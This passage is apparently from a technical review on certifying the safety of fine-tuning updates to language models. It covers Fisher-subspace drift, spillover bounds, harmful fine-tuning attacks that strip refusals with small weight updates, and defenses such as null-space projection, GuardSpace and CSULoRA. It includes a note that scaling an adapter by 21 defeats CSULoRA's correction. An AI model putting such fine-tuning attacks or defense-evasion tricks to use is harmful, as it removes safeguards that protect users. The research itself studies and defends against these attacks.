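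The same difficulty affects a static safe region. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) defines the safe updates as an ellipsoid, using the same quadratic approximation of the safety loss. In the second model, that region contains the update (a, 0) for every value of a, because the loss increase computed from F is zero. Yet the update changes z by a²/2, which is 2 for a = 2. To be a certificate, the ellipsoid would also need a proven limit on the approximation error, just as the linearized bound on scores needed a limit on curvature.

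The path training took to the final weights doesn't affect a certificate based on the finished update, but drift is a problem for anyone who approves a training run from its first gradient.

### Does the sensitive subspace really move?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* estimates a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, using either refusals of harmful requests or correct answers to science questions. In the base model, the largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. Safety training then lowered the largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers.

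Fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmless examples reversed part of this change. In the last layer's down-projection, the largest eigenvalue grew by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science answers. In the middle layers, the eigenvalues for refusals kept falling.

With a change this large, the Davis–Kahan bound places no limit on the rotation in that last-layer matrix. By Weyl's inequality, the Fisher matrix must have changed by at least 10.2 times its original largest eigenvalue. The gap Λ can't exceed that eigenvalue, so the bound on the sine is at least 20. The subspace may have rotated only a little, but the theorem can't show that.

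The researchers conclude that fine-tuning makes the final part of the refusal mechanism fragile. But the larger eigenvalue may partly result from lost refusals. Their estimate uses the gradients of fixed refusal answers, which tend to grow when the model finds those answers less likely. For a model with two possible answers, the derivative of log p with respect to the score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the squared derivative grows a hundredfold, even if nothing else about the network changes.

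### Seven datasets and an overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Three datasets were ordinary tasks: summarizing dialogues, 100 random instructions from Alpaca and 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Another contained 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected, by comparing gradients, because training on them damages safety. Two contained risky financial advice and bad medical advice, and the last consisted of 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then answered 520 harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 to 5:

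| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | LLaMA, LoRA | LLaMA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
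| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

LLaMA's harmfulness score stayed level after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score to 3.63. Some of that difference may come from the learning rate, which was twice as high for Qwen. The damage clearly depends on the content of the data, but it also depends on the model and the training method.

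The Fisher eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of matrix, as the first condition requires, though the small sample accounts for part of the drop. To predict harm, the researchers compressed each weight matrix's update in the same way as the safety gradients, then computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ. Apart from the compression, this score is twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. Computing it requires a finished update but no harmful prompts at the time of the check, so it can't be used to screen a dataset before training.

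Under full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful data than for the three ordinary tasks. It didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from those tasks, even though training on the selected examples raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. The selected examples were the hardest and most useful case because they contain nothing visibly harmful.

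An update's score depends on its size as well as its direction, and doubling the update quadruples the score. Compression makes the score depend even more on size. With 4,096 random combinations, the inner product of two vectors typically has an error of about 1/64, or 0.016, of the product of their lengths. If the cosine between an update and the safety gradients is well below 0.016, the score mostly reflects the lengths. Comparing updates scaled to equal length would show how much direction contributes.

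Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions (leading singular vectors absent from the original matrix) may make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that LoRA strengthens the curvature effect. They could not test the second explanation because computing the curvature term required too much compute, so the experiments did not measure the third condition. The experiments also compared finished models and did not track the loss over time to see whether it grows like t⁴.

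### When the overlap is there from the start

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on unintended change that holds whether or not the training path bends. They call this change fine-tuning spillover and measure it as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on another set of inputs, such as harmful requests.

Fine-tuning a linear model with output θ·x on one input can change its output on others. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the output on x = (1, 1) by one. Gradient descent can move the weights only along (1, 1), so it adds (0.5, 0.5). This also raises the output on (0, 1), which wasn't in the training data, by 0.5. The output on (1, −1) doesn't change.

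In general, each training example contributes gradients of the model's outputs, and these gradients span the fine-tuning tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues define the tangent-space overlap γₒ by finding the unit step within this space that has the smallest effect on the other inputs. The average squared effect of that step, calculated to first order, is γₒ². Let r be the total error that fine-tuning must correct, and σ the largest factor by which a step in the weights can change the outputs on the training examples. Correcting the error requires a step of length at least r/σ. In the linear case the spillover is therefore at least

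½(γₒr/σ)².

In the example, γₒ² = 0.5, r = 1 and σ = √2, so the bound is 0.125, exactly half the square of 0.5.

For nonlinear models, the theorem has the same form with a smaller constant. It assumes squared loss, gradient descent that fits the training examples completely, and few enough examples that the model stays almost linear throughout training (the "lazy" regime). It also assumes that the gradients change slowly as the weights move, and that the initial error is small relative to the limits on that change. The proof first shows that the weights must move at least a certain distance to fit the examples, then that the gradients' rotation and the model's curvature are too small to cancel the effect of that movement.

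These assumptions fit language models badly. Standard fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy. The theorem also needs the gradients of all the model's output scores to be linearly independent, and there is one score for every possible token at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000, 100 answers of 100 tokens have 1.28 billion scores, about 40% of the number of weights in a 3-billion-parameter model. When LoRA leaves the final matrix frozen, the scores at each position depend on only a few thousand activations, so their gradients can't be independent. The overlap is also a minimum, so a single direction in the tangent space with no effect on harmful requests makes the bound zero.

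Where the theorem applies, small weight changes alone don't prevent spillover. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on small synthetic problems, using a model with one attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Penalizing distance from the original weights reduced how far they moved, but large overlap still produced large spillover. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that updates of similar size can lead to very different losses of general ability, and that many methods for stabilizing training only slow degradation along the same path.

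Another experiment tested whether spillover mainly affects inputs close to the training examples. Spillover was greater on inputs farther away, but the researchers had created those inputs by increasing their variance. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles the change in its output, so some of the extra spillover is automatic. The researchers acknowledge that language models need a more detailed study.

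The theorem covers the case that the drift argument excludes. If every direction in the tangent space affects refusals, the first gradient does too, so it can't be nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions. Spillover also isn't always harmful, because it can make the model refuse harmful requests more firmly.

### A pull back toward the earlier model

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) proposes that a model's training history determines the direction in which fine-tuning damages it. Long early training shapes most of the model's behavior, and safety training then moves it a relatively short distance away. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to move it back. The paper defines a reversion direction in activation space, which points from the aligned model back toward a reference for the earlier stage.

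After one fine-tuning update, the shift in activations had an average cosine of 0.43 with this direction, which rose to 0.65 by step 20. The share of the shift's squared length along this direction grew from 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but this is a weak test because activations vary mainly along a few directions, so two unrelated shifts can overlap more than random vectors do.

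Poppi and Lukas got stronger evidence by blocking movement along the reversion direction. Harmfulness after 100 steps was then 8.5% instead of 19.0%, and the model learned the task almost as well. They conclude that the direction helps cause the early loss of safety in their setup, but don't claim that it is the only safety direction.

If the first update moves the model substantially toward the earlier model, safety can begin to erode even without curvature. This doesn't directly contradict the initial orthogonality that Springer and colleagues assume, because their assumption concerns weights and this result concerns activations. A weight gradient could have a tiny component in M and still shift activations noticeably if the Fisher eigenvalues in M are large.

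## What do harmful fine-tuning experiments show about small updates?

Experiments that remove refusals by fine-tuning put an upper limit on a model's certified radius, the norm up to which a certificate accepts every update. If one update of norm r makes the model comply with requests it used to refuse, the radius of any sound certificate must be smaller than r, even if most updates of that norm are harmless.

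An attack gives an upper limit on the largest safe radius, but only for the model, requests and measure of size used in that attack. A proof gives a lower limit. For the 32-layer example network, the layer-by-layer proof covered relative updates only up to about 4 × 10⁻¹². Attacks on real models show how much room there is for a better proof.

### Five gradient steps

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples. Training Llama on ten examples for five gradient steps raised the share of its answers with the worst harmfulness rating from 0.3% to 50%. With 100 examples, the share reached 80%.

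They did not report the size of the update, but their training settings limit it. They used AdamW, which in the first few steps moves no weight by much more than the learning rate per step. The learning rate was 0.00005, so five steps moved each weight by at most about 0.00025. The Frobenius norm of the update was therefore at most about 1 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix (0.00025 × 4,096) and at most about 1.7 for the larger feed-forward matrices. A certificate for this model that allowed every matrix to change by that much would be unsound.

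Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety less, but still substantially. After one pass through the Alpaca instructions, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which tend to produce larger updates, generally increased the damage, but more passes through the data did not always increase it.

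### Measured norms

The most useful measurements come from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples with a rank-16 LoRA. The Frobenius norm of the update, averaged over all adapted matrices, was 0.20 after one epoch, 0.47 after three and 0.70 after eight. The original model refused 96% of 50 harmful requests, and each of the fine-tuned models refused at most 20%.

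The norms of the original weights are not reported. For scale, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have a typical size of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82. An update of norm 0.20 would be about a quarter of a percent of that.

The average change of 0.20 limits the radius only for a certificate based on the average norm. Some matrices must have changed by more than the average, so a certificate based on the largest change could have a somewhat larger radius.

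Even smaller updates remove some refusals. Lee and colleagues shrank the updates from a five-epoch attack to 8 to 17% of their original norm without changing their direction. The average norm was then roughly 0.05 to 0.1, and the model refused only 48 to 78% of the requests. A certificate covering every refusal on the list would need an even smaller radius.

The limit also depends on which norm the certificate uses. In the one-epoch attack, the two largest singular values accounted for about half of the update's squared Frobenius norm, which puts the operator norm at around 0.10 to 0.14. Lee and colleagues also designed an attack that spread its update almost evenly over all 16 available directions. Its Frobenius norm was slightly larger, at 0.23, but its operator norm was only about 0.06 to 0.07. After this attack, the model refused at most 2% of the requests. The largest operator norm that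 a certificate could allow is therefore lower than the one-epoch attack suggests.

Concentrating an attack in fewer layers lowers the maximum radius that a certificate based on the total norm across all layers could guarantee. When Lee and colleagues froze all but the last four layers of Llama, the total norm of the harmful update fell to 55% of its value without freezing, while the update to each matrix that could still change grew by 57%. Refusals fell to 1% or less with or without freezing. None of these attacks was designed to find the smallest harmful update, so the true safe radius may be far below all these figures.

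### Low rank does not make an update safe

Restricting an update's rank does not reliably make up for a generous norm limit, because even a rank-one update can change behavior broadly. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2025 for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) re-examines the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training on risky financial advice. One setup uses a single rank-one adapter and multiplies the product BA by 256 before adding it to the weights, which lets the update have a large effect along its single direction. With LoRA's usual scaling, the multiplier for the study's rank-32 adapters would be 2. These experiments measure misaligned answers more than refusals, and the increase in misaligned answers over ordinary behavior depends on the training data, but they show that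 low rank is not a general safeguard.

### Useful updates are about as large

The available evidence suggests that useful fine-tuning does not produce much smaller updates than harmful fine-tuning, so a norm limit may not be able to separate the two.

With Adam, how far the weights move depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, one epoch took 25 steps. A useful adapter trained with the same settings would probably reach a similar norm after about 25 steps, on no more than 100 examples. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues report no norms for harmless updates. Paul's pilot supports it, since harmful and merely unhelpful adapters had equal norms there.

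The shape of the update does not reliably separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning either. Lee and colleagues trained 75 adapters on harmless instructions and scored each by how evenly its update was spread over the available directions. Ten ordinary harmful adapters scored from 0.30 to 0.37, well within the range for harmless ones, which went up to 0.55. The attack designed to spread its update evenly scored 0.97 and was easy to detect.

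A certificate based on norm alone would therefore have to reject nearly all useful fine-tuning of this model. Some of those rejections would be justified, because useful training can itself remove refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* fine-tuned two models on Alpaca instructions, both as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

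| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
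| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

In five of the six rows, full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples did slightly less damage than on 100. Fifty times as many steps almost certainly moved the weights further, so damage does not simply grow with the size of the update. With LoRA, safety behavior mostly remained after training on 100 examples but declined as the training set grew.

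The full fine-tuning runs are poor examples of useful training, though. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6 to 55.0. After LoRA training on the same examples, the score was 68.2. A developer who saw the drop to 55.0 would probably change the training settings before worrying about refusals.

Guard models can fail after harmless training too. Hossain and colleagues trained three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples with a rank-8 LoRA. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before training and none afterward. It seems more likely to have broken than to have learned to comply, because its answers matched neither the refusal nor the compliance keywords, and its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts had become indistinguishable.

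WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, although its activations moved less within the proposed safety subspace than the other two models' did. The comparison is weak because activations can have different scales in different models, but it gives no reason to treat a small shift as a sign of safety.

### Which directions change

Several defenses preserve more safety by controlling where an update changes the weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on a useful task and tested it with four kinds of harmful prompting. The average attack success rate was 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the half of the weights that mattered most for safety reduced it to 18.4%. When the researchers first rewrote each matrix in coordinates based on the activations from harmful prompts, freezing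 only a tenth reduced it to 14.7%.

Freezing weights helped far more here than in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which models lost most of their refusals even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. The two sets of experiments used different training data, models and attacks, so it is hard to say why.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) penalizes only the part of each training update that lies in a subspace linked to refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered attack success by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with ordinary LoRA training on harmful data, with a modest loss of usefulness.

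Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from restricting which parts of the model training could change. They trained adapters on 100 examples, of which five were harmful and the rest ordinary instructions. With no layers frozen, the model refused at most 10% of harmful requests. When they froze the first 18 of its 32 layers, it refused 74 to 92% and learned the useful task nearly as well. But with 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8 to 14%, even with those layers frozen.

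These results suggest that a certificate sensitive to direction could accept more of the useful updates than one based on norm alone. They do not prove it, because the researchers did not compare safe and unsafe updates of equal norm. Xie and Alanwar held the norm fixed while varying which layers changed, but they measured perplexity instead of refusal.

### Random changes of the same size

Refusals survive random changes to the weights much better than changes made by training. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the safety basin, a region around an aligned model in which random changes leave its safety intact. To map the basin, researchers choose a random direction, scale it to suit each layer, and measure how often attacks succeed at several distances along it.

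*HarmRLVR* (2025) used the same method on a model with an initial attack success rate of 2.5% and found a deep, wide basin. Versions of the model given harmful training had higher attack success across the whole range of distances, and the basin almost disappeared in one trained by reinforcement learning. Random changes therefore didn't easily remove refusals, or restore them after training had removed them.

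Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested random noise alongside quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They measured attack success in several ways, including a classifier of harmful behavior and a search for refusal phrases. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

| Change | Perplexity | Attack success (classifier) | Attack success (no refusal phrase) |
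|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 41.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety is fragile under simple disturbances. But even the strongest noise, which more than doubled perplexity, raised attack success by only 6 percentage points according to the classifier and 15 according to the phrase search. Quantizing the weights raised both measures by about 10 points, with much less effect on perplexity. The effect of quantization varies between models. In Qwen2-7B, it lowered attack success from 29.7% to 27.7% according to the classifier and left the phrase search result unchanged.

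They do not state the unit of the noise level, so it cannot be converted into a norm. The size of a rounding error is easier to estimate. The next table uses the illustrative matrix with entries of about 0.02 and assumes that 4-bit rounding changes a typical weight by about a tenth of that. The last two rows are averages from Lee and colleagues' attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with operator norms derived from the reported energy shares.

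| Change | Frobenius norm | Operator norm | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to bfloat16 (estimate) | 0.13 | 0.004 | Many released models already include this rounding |
| Rounding to 4 bits (estimate) | 8 | 0.26 | Answers without a refusal phrase rose from 13.3% to 22.8% in Llama-3-8B |
| One epoch on 100 harmful examples | 0.20 | 0.10–0.14 | Model refused at most 20% of requests |
| Attack spread over 16 directions | 0.23 | 0.06–0.07 | Model refused at most 2% of requests |

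By these estimates, a harmful update can be about as large as the error from storing weights in an ordinary 16-bit format. The 4-bit rounding error is about 40 times larger than the one-epoch attack in Frobenius norm and about twice as large in operator norm, but it does far less damage to refusals. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differ, but with a factor of 40, the Frobenius norm estimates could be well off and the rounding error would still be larger.

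### Why surviving noise says little about the worst direction

A linear approximation explains most of this difference. Suppose a refusal depends on one score whose gradient with respect to the weights is g. An update of length s along −g lowers the score by ‖g‖s. In a model with n weights, a random update of the same length typically changes the score by only about ‖g‖s/√n, because almost all of the update is perpendicular to g. For 8 billion weights, √n is about 89,000, so a random update would need to be about 89,000 times longer than the update along −g to typically change the score as much. In practice, random noise would destroy the model before reaching that size.

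Testing more random directions barely helps. Among N random directions, the one best aligned with −g has a cosine of about √(2 ln N / n). For a million directions, that cosine is only about five times the typical value, so the worst possible update is still about 17,000 times more effective than the worst one tested.

This also limits what we can infer from the width of a safety basin. Peng and colleagues summarize a basin with VISAGE, the average safety margin over the models they sample along random directions. They found different VISAGE scores for four models with initial attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5%, and they propose the score as an indicator of risk after fine-tuning. It may be useful for that, but an average over random directions can remain high even if a very small step in one of a few directions would remove refusal.

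A more demanding test is to move the weights in a direction chosen to cause harm. The defense in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) does this during safety training. It computes the gradient on harmful examples, takes a step of fixed length along it, and trains the model so that such steps make less progress. This direction is far more relevant than random noise. But a model that withstands one step may still fail after several, because the gradient changes with each step.

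### Gaps in the evidence

Few studies report the size of their updates, and fewer give it relative to the original weights. The detailed norms above come mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model and one source of harmful data. Experiments on closed models cannot provide more of these measurements because outside researchers never see the weights. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports an attack that lowered safety scores by more than 60% on average and also worked on three closed models. Without the update sizes for those three, the result cannot be used to limit how large an update a certificate could allow for them.

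Most of the open models in these studies have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) examines a rank-one edit to a model with 320 billion parameters, whereas the largest model Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion. A larger model might tolerate larger updates or fail after smaller ones, so a radius measured on an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't transfer to a larger one.

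Measures of safety can also conflict. Liu and colleagues quantized the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B to 4 bits, which raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232. Attack success on the broken model was 0% according to a classifier of harmful behavior, 72% according to a general safety classifier and 100% according to a search for refusal phrases. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the refusal and safety labels differed for 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In most of these, the model used no standard refusal phrase, but the safety classifier rated its answer as safe.

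Small samples add further uncertainty. Akram and colleagues used ten prompts and a single run for each configuration. Their highest refusal rate after an attack was 50% (five of ten prompts), with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%.

These weaknesses matter less for an upper limit on a certified radius than for claims about how often fine-tuning causes harm, because one update that clearly removes refusal is enough to set the limit. In Lee and colleagues' spread attack, the model refused at most 2% of the requests and the safety classifier rated 96 to 98% of its answers as unsafe, so the two measures agree. Researchers could set similar limits for other models by publishing the norms of each matrix and its update along with the safety scores, and by shrinking each harmful update until the refusals return.

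## What guarantees can be given instead?

The smallest known attacks leave little room for a certificate that accepts every update below a given norm. A developer can still get guarantees by restricting the direction of the update, computing a safe region of weights for one particular network, limiting how much of the training data an attacker can alter, or testing the finished model. These guarantees cover different inputs and have different costs:

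| Approach | What it can prove | For which inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Outputs stay exactly the same | Stored texts only | Less room for learning |
| Certified region of weights | Average performance stays above a limit | Inputs like those used to compute the region | The region shrinks rapidly as networks get deeper |
| Poisoning certificate | A few altered training records cannot change certain tokens | One prompt at a time | Every answer requires running many models |
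| Testing after fine-tuning | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | Prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts | Every fine-tuned copy needs a new test |

### Updates that vanish on stored texts

Suppose a developer stores some texts, each consisting of a harmful request and the original model's refusal. The developer runs the original model on them and records every input that each weight matrix W receives, at every token. These inputs form the columns of a matrix X, one such matrix for each W. Fine-tuning may then change the weight matrices only by updates with

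ΔW X = 0,

and must leave all other parameters, such as embeddings and normalization gains, as they were. The fine-tuned model then produces exactly the same scores as the original at every position in every stored text.

The proof is by induction through the network. The first weight matrix receives the same input in both models because the embeddings have not changed. Suppose every matrix up to some point produces the same output in both models. The steps before the next matrix, such as attention and normalization, have no changed parameters, so that matrix also receives the same input x in both models. Since x is a column of X, the new output is (W + ΔW)x = Wx. The outputs therefore match again, and by induction so do the final scores.

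This proof needs no spectral gap, Lipschitz constant or limit on the size of ΔW. The fine-tuned model repeats each stored refusal word for word under greedy decoding, and under sampling it produces each one with exactly the same probability as before. If the stored refusals to one request have a total probability of 90%, the fine-tuned model complies with that request at most 10% of the time.

The stored texts have to include the refusals as well as the requests. If the developer stores only the requests, the guarantee covers only the choice of the first answer token, because the next step takes that token as input and its activations were never in X.

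The activations on the stored texts never change, so X stays valid. Springer and colleagues' objection that projection addresses only the start of training therefore doesn't apply to these texts.

### How much room the condition leaves

Each independent column of X removes one input direction from the update. If a matrix has 4,096 inputs, storing 3,000 independent activations leaves 1,096 input directions along which it can still change, and storing 4,096 leaves none. Twenty-one texts of 200 tokens each supply 4,200 columns, which could be enough to freeze the matrix, although tokens in a shared opening, such as a system prompt, count only once.

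To store more texts, a developer can ignore directions in which the activations are small. The usual method computes C = XXᵀ and treats eigenvalues below some threshold τ as zero. Some threshold is unavoidable, because single-precision arithmetic can't reliably distinguish eigenvalues smaller than about 10⁻⁷ of the largest from zero. A stored input can then have a component of length up to √τ in the approximate null space, so the layer's output can change by up to √τ‖ΔW‖. The next layer then receives an input that isn't in X, so the exact induction fails. Bounding the final error requires the same Lipschitz constants that made the layer-by-layer bound so large.

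Prompts outside the stored set have no protection, even if they are very similar to stored ones. Suppose the only stored input is (1, 1), and the update has rows (5, −5) and (0, 0). The update maps (1, 1) to zero, but it changes the output on (1, 0.9) by 0.5. The condition doesn't limit the size of the update, so a larger update could change that output by any amount.

For a fixed list of requests, a developer could get the same assurance by running them through the finished model. The projection's advantage is that it covers every permitted update in advance.

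### What GuardSpace proves and measures

GuardSpace, the method by Zhang and colleagues that weights each matrix by its inputs on harmful prompts, also uses a null-space projection. It multiplies the adapter by a projector, computed once from the original model, so that training can't change the layer's response to the stored inputs. The researchers prove this for one layer. They collect the stored inputs from harmful prompts and don't mention including the model's answers, so even an exact projection would guarantee only the first token of an answer.

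The paper gives no threshold below which eigenvalues of C count as zero. But accuracy stayed stable as the number of prompts grew, which suggests that the code treats small eigenvalues as zero. If so, the invariance is approximate.

The measured protection is strong. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, of which 900 were grade-school mathematics problems and 100 were harmful. A classifier then checked the models' answers to malicious prompts that were not in the training data:

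| Model | Answers flagged as unsafe | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector with ordinary LoRA initialization | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Nearly all the protection came from the projector. When harmful examples made up 20% of the training data, 2.4% of answers were still flagged, compared with 60.0% for LoRA. GuardSpace also kept unsafe answers at about 3% in Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma's mathematics accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.2%, about as much as with LoRA.

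The protection evidently extends beyond the stored prompts, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The researchers expect the protection to generalize if the stored prompts cover enough kinds of malicious request. When the projector was built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with 4–6% when it was built from more than about 220.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the same kind of projection with a constraint on activations. It claims that the projection preserves the original safety alignment throughout fine-tuning, but the algebra supports this only for the inputs used to build the projector.

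### Bounding drift during training

Zhang and colleagues, who also reported low-rank safety gradients, developed safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which removes the parts of each training gradient that conflict with an estimated safety subspace. They state that SPF guarantees progress on the useful task while bounding safety drift, and report that it recovers nearly all of the original alignment, even after adversarial fine-tuning.

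By a standard argument, a drift bound of this kind needs a limit on the curvature of the safety loss as well as on the length and number of training steps. Let S be the loss on a set of refusals and h its gradient. If a training step of length s has no component along h, it has no first-order effect on S. If the curvature of S is also at most L, the step raises S by at most Ls²/2, and T such steps raise it by at most TLs²/2. With L = 1,000, s = 0.001 and T = 1,000, S rises by at most 0.5. If S is the negative log-probability of one particular refusal, a rise of 0.5 could reduce that refusal's probability from 99% to 60%.

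The argument assumes that training removes the current gradient h at every step. If it uses an old estimate that misses a component of h with length 1, the T steps can add another Ts = 1 to the loss, and the guaranteed probability drops to 22%. The proof also needs a value of L that is valid for the whole region the weights pass through, and L is the same curvature constant that is hard to bound for linearized networks. So a theorem bounding drift is useful only if someone can calculate a small enough bound for an actual model.

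### A closest safe update

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, correct an adapter after training. They start from the alignment change D, the difference between the aligned model and its base model, and find input and output subspaces that contain 95% of its energy. They split the adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie inside or outside these subspaces. The block inside both stays unchanged. Every other block b shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ, where

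λ = E_b / (E_in + 0.05E).

Here E_b is the block's energy, E_in is the energy of the unchanged block and E is the total.

The researchers prove that the corrected update is the unique solution to an optimization problem that balances closeness to the original update against a penalty on the three other blocks. "Safe" in the method's name refers to this penalty. The theorem doesn't cover the model's answers, and the researchers state that the method does not formally guarantee safe behavior.

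The formula shows why the correction can't be a guarantee. An update that subtracts the 16 leading singular components of D undoes the largest part of alignment training in that matrix, but it lies entirely inside both subspaces, so the correction leaves it unchanged. For an update entirely outside both, λ is 20, so the correction divides the update by 21. An attacker can cancel this by multiplying the adapter by 21 beforehand, because λ depends only on the ratios between the energies, which scaling doesn't change.

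On ordinary adapters, the method worked well. The researchers trained two small models on 19,000 useful examples and 1,000 harmful ones:

| Model | Measure | Original | LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success | 2.7% | 60.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction following | 73.6% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Attack success | 2.5% | 48.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Instruction following | 76.5% | 84.4% | 85.8% |

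The experiments used one random seed and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. SafeLoRA, which fully projects selected updates onto a similar subspace, reduced attack success to 4.0% for Gemma but left it at 62.1% for Llama. A method based on D can therefore work on one model and fail on another, which is consistent with how weak the evidence is that D isolates safety.

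### Certified regions of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a guarantee about behavior. Their method takes a trained model, a measure of error and a maximum average error δ. It then searches for a locally invariant domain, a connected region around the current weights in which every model has an average error of at most δ. If an update takes the weights outside this region, the developer moves them back in. The guarantee holds regardless of the new training data or algorithm.

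The researchers look for a large region, because one containing only the original weights would qualify but permit no learning. To make the calculation feasible, they use a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Enforcing the box only requires moving each out-of-range weight to its nearest limit.

Interval bound propagation checks a box of allowed weights by tracking a range for every number in the network. Suppose a classifier's correct class has weights (2, 1), the other class has weights (1, 1), and the input is (1, 1). The scores are 3 and 2. If every weight can move by up to r, the correct class scores between 3 − 2r and 3 + 2r, and the other class scores between 2 − 2r and 2 + 2r. The correct class stays ahead as long as 3 − 2r > 2 + 2r, which holds for any r below 0.25.

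In deeper networks, these ranges become inputs to the next layer. If a layer has midpoint weights A with possible deviations A_r, and inputs b with possible deviations b_r, its outputs can deviate from Ab by at most

|A|b_r + A_r|b| + A_r b_r,

where |A| and |b| contain absolute values. The calculation costs at most about four times as much as running the network once. It can also handle activation functions that never decrease, by applying them to both ends of the range. The function s in current language models' gated layers dips slightly for negative inputs, so its range needs a little more care.

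The primal-dual search for a large box uses two competing updates. One widens the box's limits, while the other adjusts a penalty on boxes whose worst-case error exceeds δ. The search needs gradients, so it uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, but the final interval check uses actual accuracy. A poor search can therefore produce a box too small to be useful, but it can't make the check wrong.

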